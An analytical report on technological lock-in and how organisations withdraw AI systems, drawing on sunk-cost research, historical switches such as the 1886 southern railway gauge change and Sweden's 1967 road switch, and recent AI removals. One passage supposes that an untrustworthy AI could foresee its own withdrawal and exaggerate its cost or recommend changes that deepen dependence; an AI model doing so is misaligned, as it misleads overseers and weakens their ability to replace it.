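In a questionnaire by Arkes and Blumer, people imagined running an aircraft company that had spent most of its budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect, when a competitor began selling a better one. Most said they would spend the rest of the money to finish the plane. When the question didn't mention any earlier spending, few chose to spend the same amount on it. Arkes and Blumer suggest that people continue because they don't want to appear wasteful.

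Later research broadly supports the sunk cost effect, though not every version of it. A meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues combined 98 results and found the effect robust. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (2025), Zhu and Feldman repeated three of Arkes's later studies on avoiding waste, with 659 participants, and reproduced the results of two. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, a 2023 replication with 821 participants, tested the claim that sunk time has less influence than sunk money. It found some support, but Chambers (2023) judged the evidence mixed in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker*.

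In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018) found that people continue with poor options because of what others have spent, as well as what they have spent themselves. Replacing the manager who bought a poor AI system may therefore do less than hoped to get an organization to drop it.

Most of this evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and a company's finance department may be more careful. Outsiders also can't easily tell the bias from the sensible reasoning in the plant example, since both lead people to keep what they have. One way to tell them apart is to ask the managers what they would do if the system had been a gift. If they are comparing future costs, their answer should stay the same.

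### Why uncertainty delays leaving

Avinash Dixit's 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* shows that a company may rationally keep operating at a loss. In his main example, a firm pays 4 to enter a market and 1 a year to operate. It can leave for free but would have to pay 4 again to return.

If the firm expected its revenue to stay the same forever, it would enter when revenue exceeded 1.10 a year, enough to cover its running costs and the interest on its entry cost. It would leave when revenue fell below 1. If revenue instead fluctuates unpredictably, by about 10% in a typical year, the firm waits until revenue reaches 1.47 before it enters, and stays until revenue falls to 0.77.

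Between those levels, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing. A firm outside the market waits to see whether good times will last, while a firm inside puts up with losses because conditions may improve and returning would be expensive. Economists call this *hysteresis*, the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. For example, a firm drawn into a market by a temporary boom may stay long after the boom ends.

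The same reasoning applies to a promise to withdraw an AI system if it stops being worth its cost. To keep that promise, the grid operator's managers would have to pay to rebuild manual dispatch, and pay again to reinstall the AI system if its performance recovered, so they would have good reason to wait. An evaluator should therefore expect them to keep the system for some time after it stops being worth its cost, and they are likely to wait longer if its results are more unpredictable.

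Uncertainty doesn't always hold a firm to its choice. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled research projects whose success is unpredictable and found that firms may abandon them quickly as prospects worsen, sometimes while they still expect a profit. The grid operator's position is closer to Dixit's example, since it runs a working service and would pay heavily to reverse its choice.

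### When an industry defends its own system

The models so far treat the rules as fixed, but the people who benefit from a system may influence them. Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000) argues that this helped keep industrial economies dependent on fossil fuels. Technologies and institutions developed together. Utilities built power stations, universities trained engineers to run them, and banks preferred to lend to companies with a proven business. Workers organised around the jobs, and regulators set rules that suited the existing system. A cleaner technology then had to compete with all of these as well as with the power stations.

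Unruh explains why a lower price may not be enough to displace an established system. His account is harder to test than Arthur's or Dixit's because he describes many causes that reinforce each other and doesn't estimate how strong each one is. Carbon lock-in also doesn't have to last. A carbon price, European pollution limits and cheaper alternatives helped Britain go from getting about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 to closing its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

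In the invented grid, the battery company that built its sites around the AI system's rapid instructions would have a strong reason to oppose a return to manual dispatch. So would the supplier and the engineers who maintain the system. The regulator might have based its reliability standards on what the system can do. Manual dispatch would then violate those standards, so the operator would also have lost part of its formal ability to go back.

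AI companies have started to spend heavily on politics, but they don't all want the same thing. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Unruh's theory suggests that companies would agree more about proposals to reduce the overall use of AI.

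### How strongly do these forces apply to AI?

Technology companies have already committed very large sums to AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that is for data centres and their chips, although the total also includes other spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

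If demand for AI were disappointing, the plant example suggests that owners would keep most of these data centres running. A plant with a full cost of 16 a year is still worth running at any price above 6. Overbuilding could therefore make AI services cheaper, which would make it harder for an operator to justify paying people instead.

This effect should fade faster for AI than it did for power stations. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, whereas a coal plant can run for 40. The chips are also general enough that a data centre can switch AI models on the same machines, so the spending ties its owner to AI computing more than to any particular system.

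A grid operator that buys AI as a service has not invested in those buildings, but it has sunk costs of its own from connecting the system to its equipment, checking that it works and training staff to use it. It may also have signed a contract that commits it to future payments, as AI companies do. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of its cloud services.

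A payment that an operator owes whether or not it uses the system may affect its decision to leave, even though it shouldn't, for the same reason that past spending shouldn't. Suppose the contract lets the operator stop using the AI system after 30 days but requires a minimum payment for five years. If it left, the operator would have to pay for the system and for new dispatchers at the same time. Few operators can borrow without limit, so its budget might not cover both.

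Network effects among AI systems depend on how they connect to other software. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Connecting five AI models to 40 tools could take 200 connectors without a shared standard, but only 45 with one, because each model and each tool needs to support the standard only once. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025. When Anthropic handed it over to a new foundation that December, the company counted more than 10,000 public servers, the programs that make tools available through the protocol.

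A standard like this works much like Farrell and Simcoe's converters, because a firm can change its AI model and keep its connections. But the protocol is also subject to network effects. If it had a serious security flaw that its developers couldn't fix without breaking compatibility, thousands of tool makers would have to switch together, and each would have a reason to wait for the others.

Market shares so far don't fit Arthur's model. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution, but OpenAI's early lead would have been decisive in a market with strong lock-in.

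The same survey found that only 11% of firms had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. This could mean that switching is difficult or that most firms were satisfied. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some of the officers also said switching was becoming harder as they built AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They had tuned the instructions for each step to one model, and a new model could change the result of every later step.

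## What do historical cases of lock-in show, including those that were reversed?

People have left entrenched systems, sometimes within two days, when they prepared together and already knew how to run the alternative. Railways in the southern United States completely changed their track gauge, and drivers in Sweden all switched to the right side of the road. Farmers who had come to depend on pesticides found it harder to change, but some did. Economic historians have had more trouble showing that societies often get stuck with a worse option. The usual examples are the typewriter keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor, and specialists still dispute whether either one displaced a better alternative.

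### Did typists get stuck with a worse keyboard?

Typists have used nearly the same keyboard layout, named QWERTY after its first six letters, since the 1870s. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, worked out most of it by trial and error to reduce jamming among the metal bars that struck the paper in his typewriter. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and made the final changes.

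*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard economists' favourite example of lock-in. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival manufacturers soon had designs that avoided jams. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

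David's explanation starts with touch typing, which developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers owned, and employers wanted the layout that most typists knew. Typists found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. No law or contract kept anyone on QWERTY, and David grants that buyers were "free to choose". A large employer could have switched layouts by retraining its staff, but few would pay for a skill that typists could take to another job.

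David's claim that QWERTY was the wrong choice rests on a rival layout that August Dvorak, a professor of education, patented in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that typists who switched to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Time magazine reported that most manufacturers offered the Dvorak keyboard but had sold only 1,000 machines with it.

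Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. In a magazine version of their argument, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), they describe searching several national libraries for a Navy study of the two keyboards before getting a copy from a Dvorak association. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists practised on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

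The Navy's figures for the Dvorak and QWERTY groups aren't comparable. For the Dvorak group, the Navy compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured gain by almost half. Without it, the QWERTY gain would be roughly 50%, still below the Dvorak group's 75%, but the Navy's report gives no details of how either group was chosen. Dvorak also appears to have run the experiment himself while he owned the patent.

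In the 1950s Earle Strong tested the Dvorak layout for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training. Dvorak supporters have long complained that Strong was hostile to the layout and that nobody else could check his raw data. His groups were also small, and he tested experienced typists, so his study provides little evidence about which layout a child should learn first.

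The later trials that Liebowitz and Margolis cite suggest that any advantage of Dvorak is small. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. At that rate, a typist would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time typing, to recover the time spent training. A layout could therefore be slightly better than QWERTY and still give experienced typists no good reason to switch.

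Retraining may not be the main obstacle to leaving QWERTY. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes a man who considered carrying a Dvorak keyboard with him, but gave up when he realised he would have to load drivers onto every Windows machine he used. It concludes that continuing burdens, rather than one-off ones, keep people on QWERTY. An evaluator who budgets only for the day of withdrawal could similarly overlook the burdens that continue afterwards.

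Economists can accept that the order of early events mattered without accepting that the result was bad. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and electronic searches to test several supposed myths about QWERTY, and found strong support for David's view that it was path dependent. In a 2009 laboratory experiment cited in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases of a market keeping an inferior product. But their participants didn't have to retrain their fingers, so the experiment left out one of David's three causes of lock-in.

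QWERTY is at most lock-in by the definitions used for the grid. Anyone with a computer can change the layout in its settings and relearn to type in about a hundred hours, and most people could find the time if they cared enough.

### How did light-water reactors come to dominate?

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, or cool the core with gas and slow the neutrons with graphite. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to become the dominant design, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Today more than 80% of the world's operating power reactors use light water.

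Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines and did extensive work on light-water designs. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The US government also wanted a civilian power station quickly, and the Navy's team already had a working technology, so the team oversaw the construction of a light-water plant at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. American subsidies then helped sell the design in Europe. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but gained experience that their rivals lacked. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was well ahead.

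Utilities and governments remained free to order something other than light-water reactors, and some did. Canada developed its own heavy-water reactors and still runs them. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades. France had its own gas-cooled design but abandoned it for light water in 1969. Only a government, or a company with government support, could realistically have reopened the choice after that, because a new design needs prototypes, fuel plants, trained engineers and regulators who understand it. China connected a new type of gas-cooled reactor to its grid in 2021, nine years after starting construction and more than 20 after starting work on a small test version. A country that can wait 25 years can therefore still choose another design, but one that needs a power station in ten years will mostly have to pick from what other countries have built recently.

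Cowan's claim that specialists considered light water inferior is harder to assess. Nobody knows how cheap or safe gas-cooled reactors would have become with as much investment. The British record isn't encouraging, since the Dungeness B plant, ordered in 1965, didn't produce electricity until 1983. But Britain built far fewer gas-cooled reactors than the world built light-water ones, so its engineers had fewer chances to learn from mistakes. The Navy's early lead is good evidence for path dependence, but only weak evidence that the world would have done better with another reactor.

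### Why can't one farmer simply stop spraying?

Any farmer is free to stop using insecticide, but one who stops alone is likely to lose much of the crop. Broad-spectrum insecticides kill pests along with the predators and parasites that used to keep them down. The surviving pests evolve resistance, so farmers spray more, which kills more predators. Insects that had done little damage can become serious pests once their predators are gone. The National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) lists both resistance and pest problems caused by pesticides among the reasons to doubt that farmers can keep depending on chemicals.

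The main alternative to chemical pesticides is integrated pest management, in which farmers count the pests in their fields, protect natural predators, adjust planting and spray only when the damage would justify it. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) uses the theory of competing technologies to explain why chemicals remained dominant despite many claims that integrated pest management was better. A farmer's results depend partly on her neighbours. If they keep spraying, their chemicals drift onto her fields and kill the predators she is trying to bring back, while resistant pests fly in from their fields.

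Even if every neighbour stopped using the chemicals, predators would take time to return. If they took three seasons and a farmer lost a third of her crop in each, she would lose a full year's harvest in total, which few farmers with debts could survive. Like the grid operator, she has lost the practical ability to go back, because the chemicals killed the predators that had been her fallback while making them seem unnecessary.

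Prices also favour spraying. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* points out that farmers don't pay for all the harm their chemicals do, and that chemical companies promote their products while nobody earns much from promoting integrated control. It concludes that integrated control needs public support.

Some farmers escaped dependence on pesticides, usually as a group. Cotton growers in Peru's Cañete Valley adopted DDT and similar chemicals around 1949. Their yields rose from about 490 kilograms a hectare in 1950 to about 730 in 1954, then collapsed to about 330 in 1956 as resistance and new pests spread. The growers got the government to ban most synthetic insecticides throughout the valley. They also brought in predators of the pests from elsewhere and set common planting dates, and yields recovered within a few seasons. The desert surrounding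 the valley made it easier for the growers to act as one farm. They were also lucky that the predators had survived elsewhere.

In Indonesia, insecticides had killed the predators of the brown planthopper, a rice pest, so in 1986 the government banned 57 products for use on rice and began to withdraw insecticide subsidies, which had covered most of the price. It also trained farmers to inspect their fields before spraying. Insecticide use fell sharply, and rice harvests kept growing.

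Arizona's cotton growers escaped their dependence on insecticide less completely. Ellsworth (2009), in *50 years of the ICC & Moving AZ Forward*, describes how new chemicals that mainly affect whiteflies became available in 1996, which let growers control the pest while sparing its predators. By 2000 cotton, vegetable and melon growers had agreed on common rules, which mattered because whiteflies move between all three crops. Ellsworth helped to develop the programme, so he isn't neutral. The growers still used insecticide, but less of it killed the whiteflies' predators. An operator that can't return to fully manual dispatch might likewise settle for a simpler automated system that leaves dispatchers more of the work.

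### How did the southern railways change gauge in 36 hours?

Early American railways served local areas, and their engineers chose different gauges, or distances between the rails. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, reports that by the 1880s at least 95% of track outside the South used the standard gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but three quarters of southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the two gauges met, workers had to unload the freight or lift each car and swap its wheels. Cars with swapped wheels had to run slowly and were more likely to tip over on curves.

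Each southern railway was free to convert its own track, but one that did so alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The railways coordinated through a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, formed in 1875 to keep prices up. It included most of the region's large carriers, and railways that refused to join lost the traffic that members passed to one another. In early 1886 the members agreed to convert together to a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard gauge for trains to run on both.

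Crews began work in the early hours of Monday 31 May and narrowed 13,000 miles of track over the next 36 hours. A railway forum post, grahame's *31st May 1886* (2023), reproduces a lower estimate of 11,500 miles.

The crews could work so fast because they had done much of the job beforehand. *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 2*, a participant's account in Scientific American Supplement, describes the preparations. Workers trimmed the wooden ties, removed about two thirds of the inside spikes from the rail that would move, and drove new spikes 3 inches further in to mark its new position. Mechanics worked out how to heat and shift the steel tyres on wheels, and how to bend a brake hanger into its new shape in under two minutes.

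They also rehearsed the change. On 20 April the writer's railway converted about 100 miles of a quiet branch, where a mistake would disrupt little traffic. About a week before the main change it converted another 200 miles, with staff from other divisions watching and helping. The sequel, Scientific American Supplement's *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, records what they learned. Crews of 24 to 26 men slowed down after five or six miles, so shorter sections worked better than the eight miles planned. Some railways offered prizes to the crews that finished first, and those crews tended to put in too few spikes. On the writer's railway, a test train had to run over each stretch before regular traffic could use it.

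Southern freight stopped for about three days. If every railway had used 25 men for each eight miles, the change would have taken about 40,000 men. At $1.50 each, which the writer's railway paid, their wages would have been about $60,000. Preparing the engines and cars probably cost much more.

Gross examined cartel records for 52 routes and found that after the change, freight moved from steamships to railways, especially on shorter routes, but total shipments didn't grow faster and shippers' prices didn't fall through 1890. He argues that the cartel gave the railways a place to coordinate and let them recover their costs by keeping the savings. Congress banned the cartel's method of sharing traffic in 1887 and cartels altogether in 1890, so if the change had come a few years later, the railways would have needed someone else to organise it. An industry body that organised a joint withdrawal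 from an AI system might also serve its members' interests better than the public's.

### How did Sweden switch to driving on the right?

Swedish drivers kept to the left for more than two centuries, though Sweden's land neighbours, Norway and Finland, drove on the right. Most cars in Sweden had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right, so overtaking was dangerous. Only Parliament could change the rule, and it could have done so at any time. The network effect was about as strong as exists, because a driver who switches sides alone will crash.

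In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. The vote was only advisory, and parliament approved the switch to the right in 1963. A commission then had four years to prepare. It rebuilt junctions, ordered buses with doors on the other side and put up new signs, which workers kept covered until the day of the switch. Its publicity campaign ranged from television programmes to milk cartons. The project cost about 628 million kronor, or roughly 80 kronor per resident. The number of cars had roughly tripled since the referendum, so waiting had probably made the switch more expensive.

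On Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads from 1 a.m. At 4:50 the remaining vehicles stopped and moved to the right-hand side, and at 5:00 they drove on. Police recorded 125 traffic accidents the following day, none of them fatal, compared with 130 to 198 on recent Mondays.

Deaths on Swedish roads fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, the year Sweden switched to driving on the right, then rose to 1,262 in 1968. The temporary fall probably came from lower speed limits and drivers' nervous caution, not from any lasting advantage of driving on the right. Still, the figures show that a whole country can change the side of the road it drives on overnight without the disaster many people feared.

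### What did the successful reversals have in common?

The southern railways and Sweden each had someone who could commit everyone to the change, a set date for it, and an alternative that their neighbours already used every day. Existing skills also carried over, since track crews could lay rails at one width as easily as another and Swedish drivers already knew how to steer, brake and judge distances. The other cases lacked at least one of these advantages, as the hypothetical grid operator would in year six.

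| Case | Coordinator | Fixed date | Known alternative | Skills for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railway gauge | A cartel | 31 May and 1 June 1886 | Standard gauge, used in most of the country | Track crews already had them |
| Swedish driving side | Parliament and a commission | 3 September 1967 | Driving on the right, as in Norway and Finland | Drivers already had most of them |
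| Pesticides in the Cañete Valley | Growers and the government | A ban, then several seasons of recovery | Natural predators, which survived elsewhere | Farmers learned them within a few seasons |
| Typewriter keyboards | None | None | Dvorak's layout, with a disputed advantage | Typists needed about 100 hours of training |
| Nuclear reactors | None between countries | None | Heavy-water and gas-cooled designs | A few countries kept them |
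| The grid in year six | The operator's managers, who can't command neighbouring grids | Possible, but more than a year away | Manual dispatch of a much simpler grid | Mostly gone |

Two successes can't prove that all four features are necessary. Gross notes that other American regions with unusual gauges had already converted by the early 1880s, without switching in a single weekend. The failed American attempt to adopt the metric system does fit the pattern. Most of the world already used metric units, and they aren't hard to learn. But the 1975 law made conversion voluntary and set no deadline, and President Reagan closed the board in charge of it in 1982.

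### Would a society that depends on AI have these advantages?

A government could probably coordinate a withdrawal and set a date for it, at least within its own borders. For example, it could order every grid operator to withdraw a faulty dispatch system by a certain day, and it could pay for the work. Coordination between countries would be harder, because each might fear falling behind the others.

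Skills are the bigger problem. If the year-six operator needed 400 days to recruit and train dispatchers, the government could set a date, but not one less than 400 days away. The railways and Sweden mostly had to change equipment, which money and planning can speed up more easily than learning, and neither had to restore a profession that had stopped training recruits.

The railways and Sweden's roads could also close for a while during the change. Shippers waited three days for their freight, and Swedes stayed off the roads for a few hours early on a Sunday. A power grid can't stop supplying electricity while its staff switch from automatic to manual dispatch, so the operator would have to run both side by side or return control to staff one district at a time.

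The southern railways and Sweden gained compatibility when they changed, because they joined a larger network around them. A country that withdrew AI while its neighbours kept using it would lose some compatibility. The pesticide cases are a better guide, because those growers went against common practice. They needed area-wide rules and several seasons, and the Arizona growers never gave up chemicals entirely. An evaluator who relied on the Swedish example would probably be too optimistic about how quickly an operator could leave.

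### How far can we trust lessons from these cases?

Economists and historians picked these cases because they are striking, so the cases are a poor guide to how often lock-in happens. David wrote that his story couldn't establish how much of the world works this way. Liebowitz and Margolis list many established technologies that were replaced, such as mainframes by personal computers and typewriters by word processing. The reversals were also picked for being striking, because a conversion that finishes in 36 hours makes a better story than one that takes 20 years or never starts.

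Proving that a society chose the worse technology requires knowing how the losing one would have developed, which nobody can observe. The historical evidence is better on what it takes to switch, because trials measured how long typists took to relearn and participants recorded how crews moved the rails. That evidence also matters more to an evaluator.

None of these technologies could make plans, though people with an interest in pesticides or reactors defended them. An AI system that plans a grid operator's work could foresee its own withdrawal and influence it, for example by recommending which dispatchers to retrain or estimating how long the change would take. If the system were trustworthy, it could make withdrawal much easier, perhaps by finding problems that the railways discovered only by converting 100 miles of track. An untrustworthy system could exaggerate the cost of withdrawal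 or recommend small changes that increased it.

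## What has happened when organisations tried to withdraw AI systems?

Most organisations that have withdrawn an AI system so far have replaced it with another. A few companies have brought people back to jobs they had automated, but usually to work alongside AI. In every well-documented case, the organisation or its users still had something to fall back on, so none was in the position of the invented grid operator in year six.

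### Three ways to leave

An organisation that gives up an AI system can move the work to another supplier, return it to people, or stop doing some or all of it. The grid operator could buy a rival dispatch system, go back to manual dispatch, or give up extras such as revising instructions every few seconds. It couldn't stop dispatch altogether, because that would cause blackouts.

To change supplier, the operator needs a good enough rival system and time to connect and test it. Even if it can choose from many suppliers, it still needs dispatchers to return to manual dispatch.

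Moving to a newer or older model from the same supplier is less disruptive than changing supplier, because the contract and most of the connections stay the same. Organisations that withdraw a system often combine several kinds of exit, moving most of the work to another system, giving some tasks to people and dropping others.

### How did the Pentagon remove Claude?

The best-documented withdrawal is the US Department of Defense's removal of Claude. The government and military had used Anthropic's tools since 2024, and the BBC reports that Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in classified government work. Analysts used Claude to search large amounts of data, write short briefs and identify potential military targets. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude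 as closer to a chatbot than an agent acting on its own. Claude was not connected to weapons, and for most of this work it helped people who were still doing their jobs.

Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace the technology during a war.

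The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, though sources differ on the day. A Reuters report in Air Force Times gives 3 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a notice on Wednesday 4 March and that the Pentagon announced the designation the next day.

A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple. It was harder to replace what people had built around Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, used prompts and workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers stood to lose the agents they had made to sift data.

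Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying one could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Some of the work went back to people. An official told Reuters that staff were searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel, a job Claude had done for them. This shows that they still knew how to do it well enough to carry on. Nobody has published figures for their work before and after the change, so we don't know how much slower they were or how much they missed.

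A Pentagon technologist said that some other staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or keep a quick way back to Claude. Like the firm in Dixit's example, they had reason to wait, because the need to leave might go away.

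*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes how a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the President's directive and one of the Pentagon's two designations on 26 March, less than a month after the order. The agency that handles purchasing for much of the government then put Anthropic back on its lists. On 27 August, the same judge permanently blocked the same designation. The Pentagon could still remove Claude under its second designation, which relied on a different law. An appeals court upheld that one on 25 September, by two votes to one according to MeriTalk.

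The six months ended in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the senior Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't say what the percentage measured. If he meant 90% of systems, the remaining 10% could easily have been the hardest to replace. On 5 October, 39 days after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

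### Had Claude already left Maven?

Accounts conflict about Maven, the most important system. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". But the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran, and several said Claude was embedded in Maven.

Both accounts could be true if Palantir had moved most of its software while some users kept access to Claude for particular tasks. No published evidence settles the matter. Michael had a reason to report a smooth transition, and several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check what they saw.

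If well-informed people can disagree like this about whether an organisation has stopped using a system, an evaluator should put even less trust in a manager's assurance that it could stop.

### A change of supplier

The removal took about 220 days, well short of the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had suggested for certification alone. He may have been too pessimistic, or the department may have shortened its usual process because the order came from the President. The department also had other suppliers to turn to. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the February order, and by 1 May the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

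The department therefore changed suppliers but kept using AI, and may even have come to rely on it more. One official told Vincent of an order that staff run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official was talking about the department's unclassified platform, not Maven, but a department trying to do without AI would probably not give such an order.

Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both were giving opinions about rival products during a dispute, and the models had changed between their statements. Kahn raised a risk neither mentioned, that people who have used one model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and after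 a switch they may check for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals. A statement by the arms maker Lockheed Martin gives this view some support. The company said in March that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, though this was a forecast by a company with contracts to protect.

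Using several suppliers would have made this withdrawal easier. But if the government had to withdraw all such models at once, the Pentagon would have to rely on the analysts who went back to Excel and any others who could still do the same.

### Why did OpenAI have to remove GPT-4o twice?

Developers also withdraw systems, which forces users to leave. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. People had been using GPT-4o for about 15 months, and some had grown attached to its flattering, agreeable manner. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of those subscribers had said they needed more time to move important uses, such as generating creative ideas, to another model.

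OpenAI did not reverse its second removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

That figure understates how attached users still were. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't have chosen it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. With hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% would also be hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them began building their own versions before the retirement. OpenAI also left GPT-4o available through its API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model.

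The six months between the two removals probably helped, because they gave people time to try the alternatives while they could still go back. But OpenAI had also made GPT-5 the default, and many people use whatever the default is. The usage figures can't distinguish people who had adapted from those who had never cared which model they used.

OpenAI now retires models quickly. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, as retired from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. These retirements give regular ChatGPT users plenty of practice at switching models, but not at working without one.

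### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access by all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It apologised to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and said that its other models would stay available.

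The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had found. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Users went back to the models they had used the week before. A writer at ServeTheHome, a site about computer hardware, had started a software project with Fable 5 and found that Anthropic's older Opus models were much less accurate at it, so the project stopped. The loss was real but limited to progress made since 9 June. Three days is too short for anyone to lay off staff, forget a skill or redesign a business around a model, so the suspension is very weak evidence that people can easily give up AI.

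The case is better evidence about how much notice an operator might get. The grid operator's contract gives its managers 30 days to prepare after they decide to withdraw, but in this case neither the customers nor the developer made the decision, and the order took effect immediately. An operator that had just handed dispatch to Fable 5 would have had to find another way to run the grid that evening.

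Fable 5 was also different when Anthropic restored it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model. A customer that had planned to wait out the suspension would have needed to test the restored version before relying on it again.

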